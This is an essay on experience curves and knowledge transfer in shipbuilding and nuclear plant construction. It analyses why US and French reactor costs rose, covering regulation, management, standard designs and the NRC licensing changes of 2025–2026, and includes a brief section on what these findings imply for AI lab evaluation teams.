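Even so, a manager who knew exactly how a better yard worked could still be unable to copy it without enough crane capacity. Among seven large yards for which Thompson gives equipment figures from late in the program, the four with above-average productivity had about 41 tons of crane capacity per shipbuilding berth, while the three below average had 27. In the Liberty program, the government paid for the cranes as well as passing on the advice.

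When firms don't share a customer, less experience may pass between them. In nuclear construction, for example, experience passed from one plant to another mainly when the same architect-engineer (the firm that designs a plant and coordinates its construction) worked on both.

### Absorptive capacity

A firm needs more than equipment to use another firm's knowledge. In 1989 the economists Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's own research both yields new information and makes the firm better at understanding and using information from elsewhere. They called this second benefit absorptive capacity. Aghion and Jaravel explain in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that if firms can use competitors' discoveries only by doing research themselves, spillovers may lead them to do more of it. This reverses the standard prediction that firms would be tempted to cut their own research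 and rely on their competitors' if knowledge leaked freely to everyone.

Aghion and Jaravel set out a simple model of how countries catch up with the most advanced one, which also helps in thinking about firms. In slightly simplified notation:

A(t+1) - A(t) = n·(γ - 1)·A(t) + m·(F(t) - A(t))

A is a country's productivity and F is the leader's. The first term is the gain from the country's own innovations, which arrive at rate n and each multiply productivity by γ. The second is the gain from imitation, which closes a share m of the gap with the leader. The leader has no gap to close, so it gains nothing from imitation. A country far behind has the most to copy, but it can still learn very little, because raising m takes research effort and skilled people, and the country may not have enough of them.

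Experiments with individuals point to a further obstacle. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave much less weight to information someone else had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. The effect persisted when the experimenters passed on the information perfectly, and even when participants watched the other person's information appear, so poor communication was not the cause.

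A field experiment in Pakistan suggests that having some experience of one's own can help people learn from the experience of others. Akram, Fleischman and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential and Social Learning*, gave households chlorine to treat their water, and gave some of them a tool for tracking their children's diarrhea before and after. A year after the researchers took the tool away, households that had used it and had neighbors who had used it were chlorinating significantly more. Households that had used the tool but had no such neighbors, or had such neighbors but had not used it, showed no lasting change. This is what absorptive capacity would predict, though families treating water differ greatly from firms building ships.

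### What this implies for AI labs

None of these studies is about AI labs, so what follows is inference. If Benkard's retention rate is used as a pessimistic guide, a lab that runs an evaluation every three months would lose about 12% of its experience between runs, while one that runs it once a year would lose 39%. Frequent releases reduce this loss, but each release also changes the product. Lockheed lost 30% of the value of its experience in moving between two versions of the same airplane, the second with a shorter fuselage and a new galley, and two generations of AI model may well differ by more than that. For a lab that releases a model every few months, the change of model probably erodes more experience than the passage of time.

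A stable evaluation protocol could reduce that loss. The model would change, but the tasks, equipment and scoring would stay the same, so the staff could reuse most of what they had learned. When the lab had to replace the tasks, it would lose part of that experience.

When an experienced evaluator moves to another lab rather than leaving the industry, the new lab gains some of the knowledge the old one loses. How much it gains depends on how specific that knowledge is to the old lab. In Benkard's example, a welder can use a welding device anywhere, but knowing the details of a particular assembly is useful only where people build it. Similarly, an evaluator's skill in designing a biology test should transfer easily, but familiarity with one lab's internal software should not. If labs used common protocols, more of what evaluators know would transfer, and new hires would be useful sooner.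 Written procedures and working code would also preserve more knowledge when someone left, as Boeing's templates did.

If theta were the same, labs would learn less from each other than the shipyards did, because there are far fewer frontier labs than there were yards. With five equally experienced labs and the invented theta of 0.1, the other four together would add only 40% to what each lab had learned for itself. Theta would have to be almost four times as high to match the earlier shipyard example. That is possible, because labs can easily copy test code, but they also compete with one another and have no one like Vickery who can walk into each lab and report what the others do better.

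Labs would also have to believe what other labs told them. If Conlon et al.'s results hold inside companies, a lab's staff will tend to discount another lab's findings and repeat the work. Some repetition is useful because it can catch mistakes, but it reduces the saving from sharing. Absorptive capacity also limits the saving. A lab that closed its evaluation team because it could borrow another lab's protocol would save on salaries at first, but it would have nobody who could tell when the protocol had stopped working.

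## Why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build

Engineers who estimate the cost of nuclear plants have long assumed that experience will lower it. Under one international guideline, total cost should fall by 6% with each doubling of capacity once the industry has built about 8 gigawatts of a design (roughly eight large reactors). In the United States, cost rose instead. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a learning rate of -115% for American plants, which means that cost rose by 115% with each doubling. If the first plant cost 100, a plant built after three doublings would cost 83 under the guideline and almost 1,000 at the American rate.

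That rate does not show that building plants made later ones more expensive. Capacity grew over the same years that rules multiplied and reactors got bigger, so the effect of cumulative output is again hard to separate from the effect of time. An industry average could also hide savings on individual designs if utilities kept moving to newer, more expensive ones.

Eash-Gates and colleagues checked this second possibility by plotting costs separately for the four standard reactor designs that had passed 8 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. Costs rose within all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. Using a standard reactor evidently did not prevent costs from rising. This doesn't show that standardization raised them, because plants with the same reactor often differed in much of the surrounding design, and France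 and South Korea, which built more uniform plants, avoided increases on this scale.

### Where the money went

The US Department of Energy kept a database that split the cost of a nuclear plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine generator or the engineers' office. Eash-Gates and colleagues used it to compare the costs of two plants with the same Westinghouse reactor design, one in 1976 and one in 1987. They calculated each account's share of the total change in cost. Few accounts fell, and those that did fell only slightly.

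Indirect costs, which cover support for construction rather than the materials, equipment and labor that go into the plant itself, made up 72% of the increase. The largest increases were in home-office engineering and planning, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. At Boeing's B-17 plant, a growing office staff had helped to cut labor on the shop floor, but in nuclear construction the office staff and the on-site labor both grew.

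The accounts don't show why engineering hours were needed. An hour of redesign would be entered in the same account whether it resulted from a new safety rule or a mistake in a drawing. The database's last edition, from 1988, lists causes without estimating how much each contributed: the rapid spread of regulations and standards, the reactions of owners and designers to them, constantly changing designs, too little time between engineering and construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale resulting from all of these.

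### Taking apart the containment building

To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled one structure in detail. The containment building is the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor, which keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its shape is simple enough for the researchers to take the dimensions from public drawings. They calculated its direct cost per watt of plant capacity by adding up this expression for each material:

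(V/Q)·(f·p + w/v)

V is the volume of the structure and Q is the plant's electrical output. The material fills a fraction f of the volume and has a price p. Workers earn an hourly wage w and install a volume v per hour of labor. If v falls, the same structure takes more hours to build, so its cost rises even if the drawings, wages and prices stay the same.

The researchers then divided the total increase among these variables, using logarithms because some of the variables multiply each other. Suppose the labor cost of a cubic meter rises from 100 to 240 because wages rise by 20% and workers install half as much per hour. The logarithm of 1.2 is about 0.18 and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Dividing the increase of 140 in that proportion gives about 29 for wages and 111 for slower work.

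The cost of the containment building rose between 1976 and 1987 even though its design did not change, mainly because work slowed. Steelworkers installed 40% less per hour and concrete workers 50% less. The drop in concrete workers' output would double the labor cost of each cubic meter. Productivity also fell across the American construction industry, but five to six times more slowly.

Eighty percent of the cost increase since 1976 came between 1987 and 2017. The biggest cause in those years was a steel shell five times as thick. Westinghouse's newer reactor, the AP1000, separates the steel shell from the concrete building so that air can flow between them and cool the reactor in an emergency with less help from operators. Because the two layers no longer support each other, each has to be stronger.

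Finally, the researchers traced these changes to human activities. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase in containment cost to "process interference, safety", meaning the effect of on-site inspectors and other safety staff on the pace of construction. They attributed another part to "worsening despite doing", which covers problems that no rule required, such as poor morale and missing tools. The rest came mainly from research and development, including the thicker shell.

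The 30% is a rough estimate. For the years up to 1987, the researchers attributed the slowdown on site to all three activities together, relying on engineering knowledge and published accounts from the time. Nobody measured how many hours crews lost to inspections and how many to missing equipment. The direct cost of the containment was also only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, so the 30% is not regulation's share of the total cost. It also leaves out any safety demands that influenced the new design.

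### From a new rule to a higher cost

New requirements add the most cost when they arrive after part of a plant has been built. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction practice grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied the changes to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work.

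A 1971 court decision had begun to change the rules for much of the industry at once. Environmental groups had challenged the licensing of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was not properly considering the environmental effects of the plants it licensed. The AEC had to revise its regulations. Pielke cites a count of 88 reactors affected by the decision, all between applying for a permit and receiving an operating license.

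A change like this adds costs beyond those of redoing work. A designer who has seen the rules change twice has good reason to prepare for a third change by specifying a stronger support or a more exact analysis than the current rule requires. The 1988 database treats such reactions as a separate cause of rising costs. It also describes the extreme precision expected in analyses and inflexible quality checks as problems. An overly exact specification creates more work later because builders need permission to deviate from it.

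In a survey at nuclear construction sites, workers were unproductive during 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools or materials had not arrived, too many people were working in the same space, or different trades had conflicting schedules. Design changes would have made these problems worse, although a badly run site can have them even when regulation plays no part.

As the schedule lengthens, the plant is exposed to more new rules. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how strong this feedback can be. If a plant would take T₀ years to build under fixed rules, r new rules arrive each year, and each delays completion by d years, then the total construction time is:

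T = T₀ + r·d·T, so T = T₀/(1 - r·d)

Suppose a plant would otherwise take six years to build, and each new rule issued during construction adds a tenth of a year. With two new rules a year, the plant takes seven and a half years. With four, it takes ten, so doubling the rate of new rules more than doubles the delay. With ten, each year of construction adds another year of work, and the plant is never finished.

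Longer construction raises a plant's cost even when it requires no extra materials, because the owner must keep paying for supervisors and rented equipment. The owner also pays more interest. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. High interest rates contributed to this increase, but so did delays, which gave interest more time to accumulate.

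This sequence fits the definition of a cost ratchet, although in some of the new guides the AEC may have been writing down what its reviewers already expected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, and the NRC's *No Undue Risk* explains that the AEC started with few firm criteria because it did not want to stifle a young industry, and published its first general design criteria only in 1971. Written rules can save a builder from guessing what a reviewer will accept, but these caused trouble because so many arrived while dozens of plants were half built.

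### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring more documentation of construction work and permanently extending its limited resident inspector program to every commercial plant. Nuclear construction workers installed much less material per hour in 1980 than in 1979.

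Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, estimated how much the accident delayed other plants. They used 128 observations from the United States and France and two linked equations, which in simplified form are:

ln(cost) = a·ln(time) + other factors

ln(time) = b·(after Three Mile Island) + other factors

The other factors include the reactor's size, its builders' experience and a general trend over time. Two equations are necessary because cost and construction time affect each other. For example, a utility may spend more to finish sooner, which would make delay look cheaper than it is. The researchers therefore used expected growth in electricity demand to predict construction time. A utility that expects demand to grow has a reason to build faster, but its forecast should not change the cost of building.

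For American plants, b was 0.272. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means construction took e^0.272, or 1.31, times as long after the accident. In the same paper, the researchers also looked at construction times alone in six countries and estimated a larger American increase, about 54%. The lower estimate, 31%, comes from the model that also includes cost.

In that model, the accident had no significant direct effect on overnight cost, but it raised cost indirectly by lengthening construction. The size of this indirect effect is less certain than its direction. With a at 1.93, a plant that took 31% longer to build would cost about 69% more. In a second version of the model, which adds a measure of nuclear innovation, a is 1.06 and the same delay raises cost by only about 34%.

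Pielke gives much higher figures. Plants under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterward had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants completed before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke attributes the extra cost to rework and redesign because overnight cost excludes interest, but that measure still includes idle workers and longer supervision. The comparison also has a selection problem. A plant begun in 1970 would be in the earlier group if it finished on time but in the later group if it was already badly delayed, so the groups would differ somewhat even if the accident had changed nothing. The estimates from Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel are a better guide because they allow for other differences between plants. Costs had also been climbing for years before 1979, so the accident can explain only part of the rise.

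### Regulation or management

Pielke calls the retroactive application of new safety requirements the best-documented cause of rising costs in the United States. The 1988 database supports this view. The people who compiled it were following the industry at the time, and they attributed most of the increase in capital cost to activities "related to meeting accountability type requirements", such as regulatory reviews, inspections and equipment testing.

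Yet some companies built plants far more cheaply and quickly than others under the same regulator. The database describes two versions of a plant entering service in 1987, one based on typical American experience and the other on a small group of the cheapest projects. The typical plant had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and took 98 months to build, compared with $1.46 billion and 72 months for the other. Because the two plants are the same size, type and year, federal rules are unlikely to explain the whole difference in cost.

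Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, built a model of this gap. Including interest, it comes to $1.31 billion, which they divide as follows:

| Cause of the extra cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Rework | 47.7% |
| Low productivity on site | 30.1% |
| Additional financing | 18.2% |
| Supply delays | 4.0% |

They then assign 42.7% of the rework to the companies that designed and managed the project, 36.1% to the regulator and 21.2% to construction subcontractors. On these figures, rework caused by the regulator accounts for about 17% of the whole gap.

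These shares depend heavily on the ratings the researchers chose for the competence of the designers and subcontractors, and on their assumption that the regulator was to blame for any rework that arose from incomplete designs. The model's baseline is also the better plant, which had to comply with the 1987 rules too, so the model can't count any cost that regulation imposed equally on both plants. For both reasons, its 36% is not independent support for the 30% that Eash-Gates and colleagues found for the containment.

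There is other evidence that management mattered. Forsyth and colleagues cite a government study in which overnight cost was 35% lower when the utility managed construction itself instead of hiring another firm. However, the utilities willing to manage construction may have been the more capable ones. The recent Vogtle project in Georgia, which added two AP1000 reactors to an existing plant, also had problems that a regulator didn't create. Pielke reports that the project began with inadequate engineering, that its modules arrived late and incomplete, and that some of its components failed 40% to 80% of their tests.

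The same event can support both sides. In a comment on Pielke's article, someone who says they were the NRC's project manager for the Shoreham plant in New York recalls that, near the end of licensing, the owner had to construct a new building for three emergency diesel generators because the supplier of the original generators had ignored the quality requirements. In a cost database, the new building would look like late rework to satisfy a regulator, but the supplier's failure caused it. The work also mattered for safety, because a plant that loses outside power depends on those generators to keep its reactor cool.

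Jessika Trancik, one of the researchers behind the containment study, concludes that the projects lacked resilience to changing conditions, including changes in safety rules, according to MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*. Her conclusion fits most of this evidence. A well-run project with a finished design could absorb a new rule at moderate cost. The same rule would cost much more on a site where the drawings were incomplete and crews were already getting in each other's way. Because regulation and poor project management multiplied each other's effect on cost, no single percentage can measure how much of the rise regulation caused.

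### What the extra money bought

Knowing who caused the increase would not show whether it was wasteful. Defenders of the added safety can point to real weaknesses in the early plants. In the early 1970s, some tests and computer models suggested that the emergency systems for cooling a reactor after a major leak might not always work, though the evidence was uncertain and experts disputed it. After contentious hearings, the AEC set criteria so strict that some designers changed their fuel significantly and one utility closed an older plant rather than comply. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged hundreds of safety-related cables. *No Undue Risk* concludes that the upgrades made American plants safer and more reliable, though it is the regulator's own account of its work.

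Owners of licensed plants complained that many of the safety upgrades regulators required were expensive and had uncertain benefits. By 1976 the AEC and its successor had required 64 upgrades at Humboldt Bay, a California plant that had opened in 1962, and 42 of them were specific to the plant's unusual design. The regulators and the owners could both be right, since some of the 64 upgrades may have removed a serious danger and others almost none.

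Construction records list dollars, hours and dates, but they don't show which spending made plants safer. Measuring that requires knowing how likely a severe accident was before and after each change, and severe accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate those probabilities from one plant's experience. In addition, some of the spending that followed the Calvert Cliffs decision protected rivers and wildlife rather than people living near a reactor, so it would show no benefit in a study of accident risk.

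The categories in the cost studies can also mislead. The containment study puts the AP1000's thicker shell under research and development, but the shell is part of a cooling system that relies less on operators, and it may be the study's clearest example of money spent on protection. The "interference" category includes both pointless waiting and inspections that caught bad work. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that a 10% larger stock of nuclear patents was associated with costs about 14% higher, and they suggest that innovation made reactors safer as well as more expensive. Their data show the higher costs, but the evidence for the safety gain comes from other research.

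American plants operated more safely in the decades after Three Mile Island, but operators also improved their training and began to share lessons, so the new hardware wasn't the only reason. The construction record can establish only that the United States added protection in an expensive way. Installing a better cable during the original construction costs much less than tearing out a wall to install it later, and gives the same protection.

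### The backfit rule

A "backfit" is a change to a plant after regulators have approved the plant. The AEC adopted a rule on backfits in 1970, but it did not require regulators to weigh costs. The NRC introduced a stricter version in 1985. A federal court struck that version down in 1987 because it seemed to let the agency consider cost even when setting the minimum level of safety required by law. The NRC corrected this in 1988, and the rule is still section 50.109 of its regulations.

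The rule requires the NRC to show that a backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. It covers new regulations and also new interpretations of old ones, which can be just as expensive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has 30 years left to run, and a $50 million backfit would halve the yearly chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. If that chance was 1 in 10,000 before the backfit, the backfit prevents an expected $150 million of damage and is worth its cost. If it was 1 in 100,000, the backfit prevents only $15 million and is not. The test forces the regulator to state its reasoning, but the regulator can still make the wrong decision, because its estimate of the risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

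The NRC can skip the cost-benefit test when a plant does not comply with its license or existing rules, when a change is necessary for adequate protection (the minimum the law requires), or when the NRC is defining or raising that minimum. These exceptions are hard to do without, since a company should not be able to keep an unsafe plant running by proving that repairs are expensive. But they also let the NRC make some of its largest demands without comparing costs and benefits. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power with equipment such as portable pumps, and it justified the order as necessary for adequate protection.

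A smaller case shows how broadly regulators can interpret the compliance exception. In 2015 NRC staff told the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois that the plants' safety analyses violated existing requirements, even though the agency had approved the analyses years before. In 2016 the NRC withdrew its demand that the owner comply, but only after the owner appealed and a review panel found that the staff had changed its position.

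The rule's effect on construction cost is almost impossible to judge because most American plants were complete or nearly complete by the time the strict version took effect. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel counted only two completed in the United States between 1990 and 2013. The rule also has a more basic limitation, which is that it tests each new requirement separately and doesn't test whether old ones are still worth their cost. It can slow the growth of requirements, but removing old ones takes a different procedure.

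### The licensing overhaul since 2025

The current attempt to reverse course began on May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, including stricter limits on when it may demand design changes after construction has started.

The NRC's main licensing proposal, published on July 1, 2026, contains 17 sets of changes, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency can currently order a change to a reactor design it has certified in advance for repeated use because the change would increase standardization. The proposal would end that power, which could force a builder to alter a plant halfway through construction to keep it like the others. Companies would also get more freedom to make minor changes themselves. The NRC cites Vogtle, where the owner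 needed approval for changes that may not have been important to safety, partly because applicants had put more detail than necessary into the most tightly controlled part of the design.

A companion proposal would replace the principle that radiation doses must be "as low as is reasonably achievable" with explicit numerical limits. Officials argue that the principle led to open-ended demands to reduce doses that were already very low. The requirement does tighten as shielding improves, because lower doses become achievable. But it also protects workers when a fixed limit would allow a dose that is easy to avoid.

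The NRC estimates that its July licensing package would save itself and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That estimate covers only cost, and even supporters of nuclear power have some concern about safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* expects many of the proposals to make licensing more efficient, but it calls for guardrails to preserve adequate protection and asks the NRC to publish the advice its staff gives the commissioners.

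A second large proposal followed in September. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), it would change how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which the backfit rule covers, and would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping.

The NRC has so far completed narrower changes. In April 2026, under a separate law passed in 2024, it gave itself more flexibility in how it conducts the hearings it must hold before licensing a plant (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). In October it finalized a rule that lets companies support a license application with test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order. Applicants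 must still identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, so they can reuse evidence only to the extent that the two are alike.

In November the NRC announced another rule, limiting its independent committee of safety experts to reviewing novel designs and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The tighter limits on design changes during construction will take longer. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that the agency hoped to put a final version of the package containing those limits before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

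## What standard designs did for nuclear costs

Standard designs had a much better chance of lowering costs in France than in the United States. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered all 58 reactors in the main French program and acted as its own architect-engineer. EDF bought reactors in large batches and made most design changes only between batches. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company in the program's early years, recalled telling engineers who had a clever improvement to save it for the next series.

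The rules were stable too. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found no documented case before 2000 of French regulators acting independently of the government bodies behind the program. EDF therefore avoided the retroactive rules that disrupted American sites, although a regulator that never opposes a project may also miss dangers. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a large American sample.

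### How much French costs rose

French reactor costs rose despite the standard designs. Grubler estimated that the last four reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after inflation. In the 2010 version of the study, Grubler called the French program a case of negative learning.

Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, only France's total construction spending for each year. Grubler assumed that spending on a reactor climbs to a peak and then falls, and used this pattern to spread each year's total over the capacity under construction. The method works best when a country is building many reactors at once. After 1990 France was building so few that Grubler could give only one average for the whole period, and that average has a large effect on the result. Between 1974 and 1990, the cost estimates rise by a factor of about 2.4.

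In 2012 the French national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published what EDF had spent on each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) found that Grubler's figures were accurate for the first reactors but much too high for the last ones. In the audited accounts, cost per kilowatt grew by an average of 3.8% a year rather than 9.0%, and the last pair cost 1.5 times as much as the first. Their 2015 article, *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, gives the same ratio.

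The ratio of 1.5 depends on which reactors one compares. The next-to-last pair, at Chooz, cost almost twice as much as the first. The final series averaged about 1.65 times the cost of the first series, a comparison closer to Grubler's. All these ratios are far below 3.5, and even further below the sevenfold rise that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report for the United States.

This table shows the audited costs within each type of reactor, along with Grubler's construction times. Costs are in 2010 euros per kilowatt, and a range means EDF completed several pairs in the same year.

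| Type and size | Reactors | Average months to build | Earliest pair | Latest pair | Average of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0, 900 MW | 6 | 63 | 836 | 886–899 | 874 |
| CP1, 900 MW | 18 | 65 | 822–1,217 | 1,093 | 1,066 |
| CP2, 900 MW | 10 | 67 | 1,120 | 978 | 1,124 |
| P4, 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 | 1,531 | 1,287 | 1,276 |
| P'4, 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 | 1,358 | 1,305 | 1,219 |
| N4, 1,450 MW | 4 | 126 | 1,635 | 1,251 | 1,443 |

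In each of the last four reactor types, the latest pair cost 4% to 23% less than the earliest. The fall was not steady, since the second pair of P'4 reactors to enter the accounts cost 1,083 euros per kilowatt and the last pair cost 1,305. The first pair was the most expensive in each of the three larger types, but the average cost usually rose from one type to the next.

### How each new type restarts the curve

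Costs can fall within every type and still rise across the program. Suppose the cost of a reactor follows an ordinary experience curve, but one that starts again with each type:

C = S·n^(-b)

Here n counts only reactors of the current type, and S is the cost of the first one. With a learning rate of 8% and a first reactor that costs 100, the eighth costs 78. If the utility then moves to a type whose first reactor costs 130, the eighth of that type costs 101. A third type that starts at 169 ends at 132. An analyst who plotted all 24 reactors on one curve would find negative learning, even though experience lowered the cost of every type. At the first switch, the utility would also pay 130 for a new reactor when another of the old type would have cost about 77.

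Escobar Rangel and Lévêque looked for this pattern statistically, but EDF's history made it hard to find. The company's reactors became larger and slower to build as its experience grew, so an ordinary regression on the 29 pairs could not separate these influences. The researchers turned to principal component regression, which first combines variables that move together and then estimates how the combinations affect cost. It gave these coefficients for each additional reactor:

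- All reactors EDF had completed: +0.012
- Reactors of the same size: -0.005
- Reactors of the same type: -0.006

One more reactor of an existing type adds one to all three counts, so the effects almost cancel and cost stays about the same. A new type in a new size resets the last two counts to zero, which erases the savings from them. Liu's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* similarly describes French costs as stable within a design and higher after each change of design.

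The positive coefficient doesn't show that experience itself made reactors more expensive, because the total reactor count grew along with everything else that changed over the program, including reactor size. The effect of size is especially hard to isolate because EDF changed size only when it also changed the design. In the French data, larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. But Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who also had data on American reactors in a wider range of sizes, found that a reactor 10% larger cost about 5% less per kilowatt, even after allowing for its longer construction. The French result may therefore reflect the cost of new designs more than the cost of size.

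Grubler blames the redesigns on the organizations' different goals. EDF wanted more output from each reactor, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership. The N4, the first entirely French design, had trouble with its digital control system, and a design flaw caused a cooling pipe to leak. Grubler also notes that France had ordered more reactors than it needed and spread the last orders over more years to preserve jobs and skills. That would have raised costs under any design.

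Some of the extra spending may have made reactors safer. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the more expensive reactors had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and fewer unplanned losses of output. Grubler thinks safety contributed little to the rise in costs because it was never a main reason for the redesigns. Both could be right, since a redesign done for other reasons can also improve safety. But the shutdown records cover each reactor's operating life, so they also reflect how well people ran and maintained it.

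### Whose experience lowers the cost

EDF built every French reactor, so the French accounts can't show whether the saving came from repeating the design or from keeping the same builder. The 128 observations that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel collected from France and the United States can help, because several American firms built reactors of the same design. For each reactor, the researchers divided the country's previous experience into four counts, according to whether the architect-engineer and the design were the same. They then estimated the effect of each count on cost and on construction time:

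| Reactors already completed | Direct effect on cost | Effect on construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm, same design | -0.142 | 0.009 (not significant) |
| Same firm, other designs | 0.025 (not significant) | 0.026 |
| Other firms, same design | 0.046 (not significant) | 0.010 (not significant) |
| Other firms, other designs | -0.068 (not significant) | 0.141 |

Each number is roughly the percentage change from 1% more experience of that kind. Only a firm that had built the same design before gained a direct saving. The estimate for other firms' experience with the design is uncertain, so that experience may have brought a small saving, but not one as large as the firm's own experience did.

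A reactor took about 10% longer to build when other firms had completed twice as many reactors of different designs. The researchers conclude that knowledge gained on one kind of reactor does not transfer directly to another. That would explain why the experience did not help, but not why it seemed to do harm. The number of these other reactors was highest late in the American program, so the result may reflect problems that grew with the industry, even though the model allows for a general trend over time.

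The 2013 working paper converts the top row into a saving of 12.4% on the second reactor of a design by the same firm. It adds the direct effect to the small effect through construction time, using 1.933 as the effect of time on cost:

-0.142 + 1.933 × 0.009 = -0.1246

In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's model, going from one reactor to two lowers cost by about 8%. Experience enters the model as a logarithm, so the doubling multiplies cost by 2^(-0.1246), or 0.917.

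The abstract of Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's 2015 *Energy Policy* article repeats that learning was significant only for designs built by the same architect-engineer, but gives no percentage. Lévêque and Bizet (2016), in *Nuclear power economics*, put the saving on the second unit at 14%. If they made the same conversion, the saving per doubling is about 9%. A learning rate of 8% or 9% is well below the 20% Wright found for airplanes, but slightly above the 6% in the international guideline for nuclear plants.

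More nuclear patents were associated with higher costs, but the saving from repeating a design hardly changed when the researchers controlled for patents. A builder could therefore be getting better at building an existing design while research made the next design more expensive.

### The gain from building few designs at once

A country can also save time by having few designs under construction, even if nobody has finished one yet. Factories can make similar steam generators and turbines in the same period, and the safety authority has fewer designs to review. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured this with a concentration index:

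H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one design's share of the reactors under construction when work on a new reactor begins. H is 1 if all of those reactors have the same design and 0.2 if they are divided equally among five designs. H averaged 0.15 in the United States, about what six or seven equally common designs would give, and 0.47 in France, about what two would give.

The coefficient of H on the logarithm of construction time was -0.566. Moving from the American average to the French one therefore changes construction time by this factor:

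e^(-0.566 × 0.32) = e^(-0.181) ≈ 0.83

Construction would be about 17% shorter. Multiplying the exponent by 1.933 gives the resulting change in cost:

e^(-0.181 × 1.933) = e^(-0.350) ≈ 0.70

On these figures, building fewer designs at once would cut cost by about 30% through faster construction alone. The 17% is more reliable than the 30%, because delay has a much weaker effect on cost in the version of the model that includes patents, which lowers the saving to about 18%. The estimated direct effect of H is to raise cost. That estimate is too imprecise to count as evidence of harm, but including it would reduce the 30% saving to slightly under 20%.

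Doubling the number of reactors being built at once shortened construction time by about 5% but raised cost by about 13% overall, perhaps because the projects competed for the same suppliers and skilled workers.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also compared construction times in six countries:

| Country | Average concentration index | Average years to build |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.86 | 8.6 |
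| South Korea | 0.67 | 4.9 |
| France | 0.47 | 6.5 |
| Canada | 0.36 | 7.1 |
| Japan | 0.34 | 4.1 |
| United States | 0.15 | 9.3 |

Building few designs doesn't guarantee fast construction. Britain built very few designs at a time and was almost as slow as the United States, while Japan had a more varied program than South Korea and built faster. When the regression allows for lasting differences between countries, concentration still helps, but by less than in the first model. The same move from the American average to the French one would shorten construction by 9% to 14%.

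### South Korea and China

South Korea is often the main counterexample to the idea that nuclear costs always rise. The best-known studies had covered only the United States and France, so Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They found that costs fell in South Korea, which had imported foreign designs and then built up its own suppliers.

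Critics, including Grubler, objected that the study used overnight cost, which leaves out interest, and that it included early experimental and demonstration reactors. Such reactors tend to be small and expensive for their output, so including them can make later plants look like an improvement. Both objections matter for a claim about nuclear power worldwide, but they seem weaker against the Korean result. South Korea began with commercial reactors bought from abroad, and it built quickly, which left less time for interest to accumulate.

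The critics prefer a cost that includes interest, which makes sense for a utility deciding what to build. Overnight cost is more useful for studying what builders learned, because changes in interest rates don't directly affect it. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, so both sides of the dispute had published positions before they analyzed the data.

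China has the largest recent program. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs there halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly steady since. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years. The paper credits stable regulation, cheap state financing and, above all, the replacement of imported equipment with Chinese equipment. Some Chinese-made parts, such as charging pumps and ring cranes, cost half as much as the imports.

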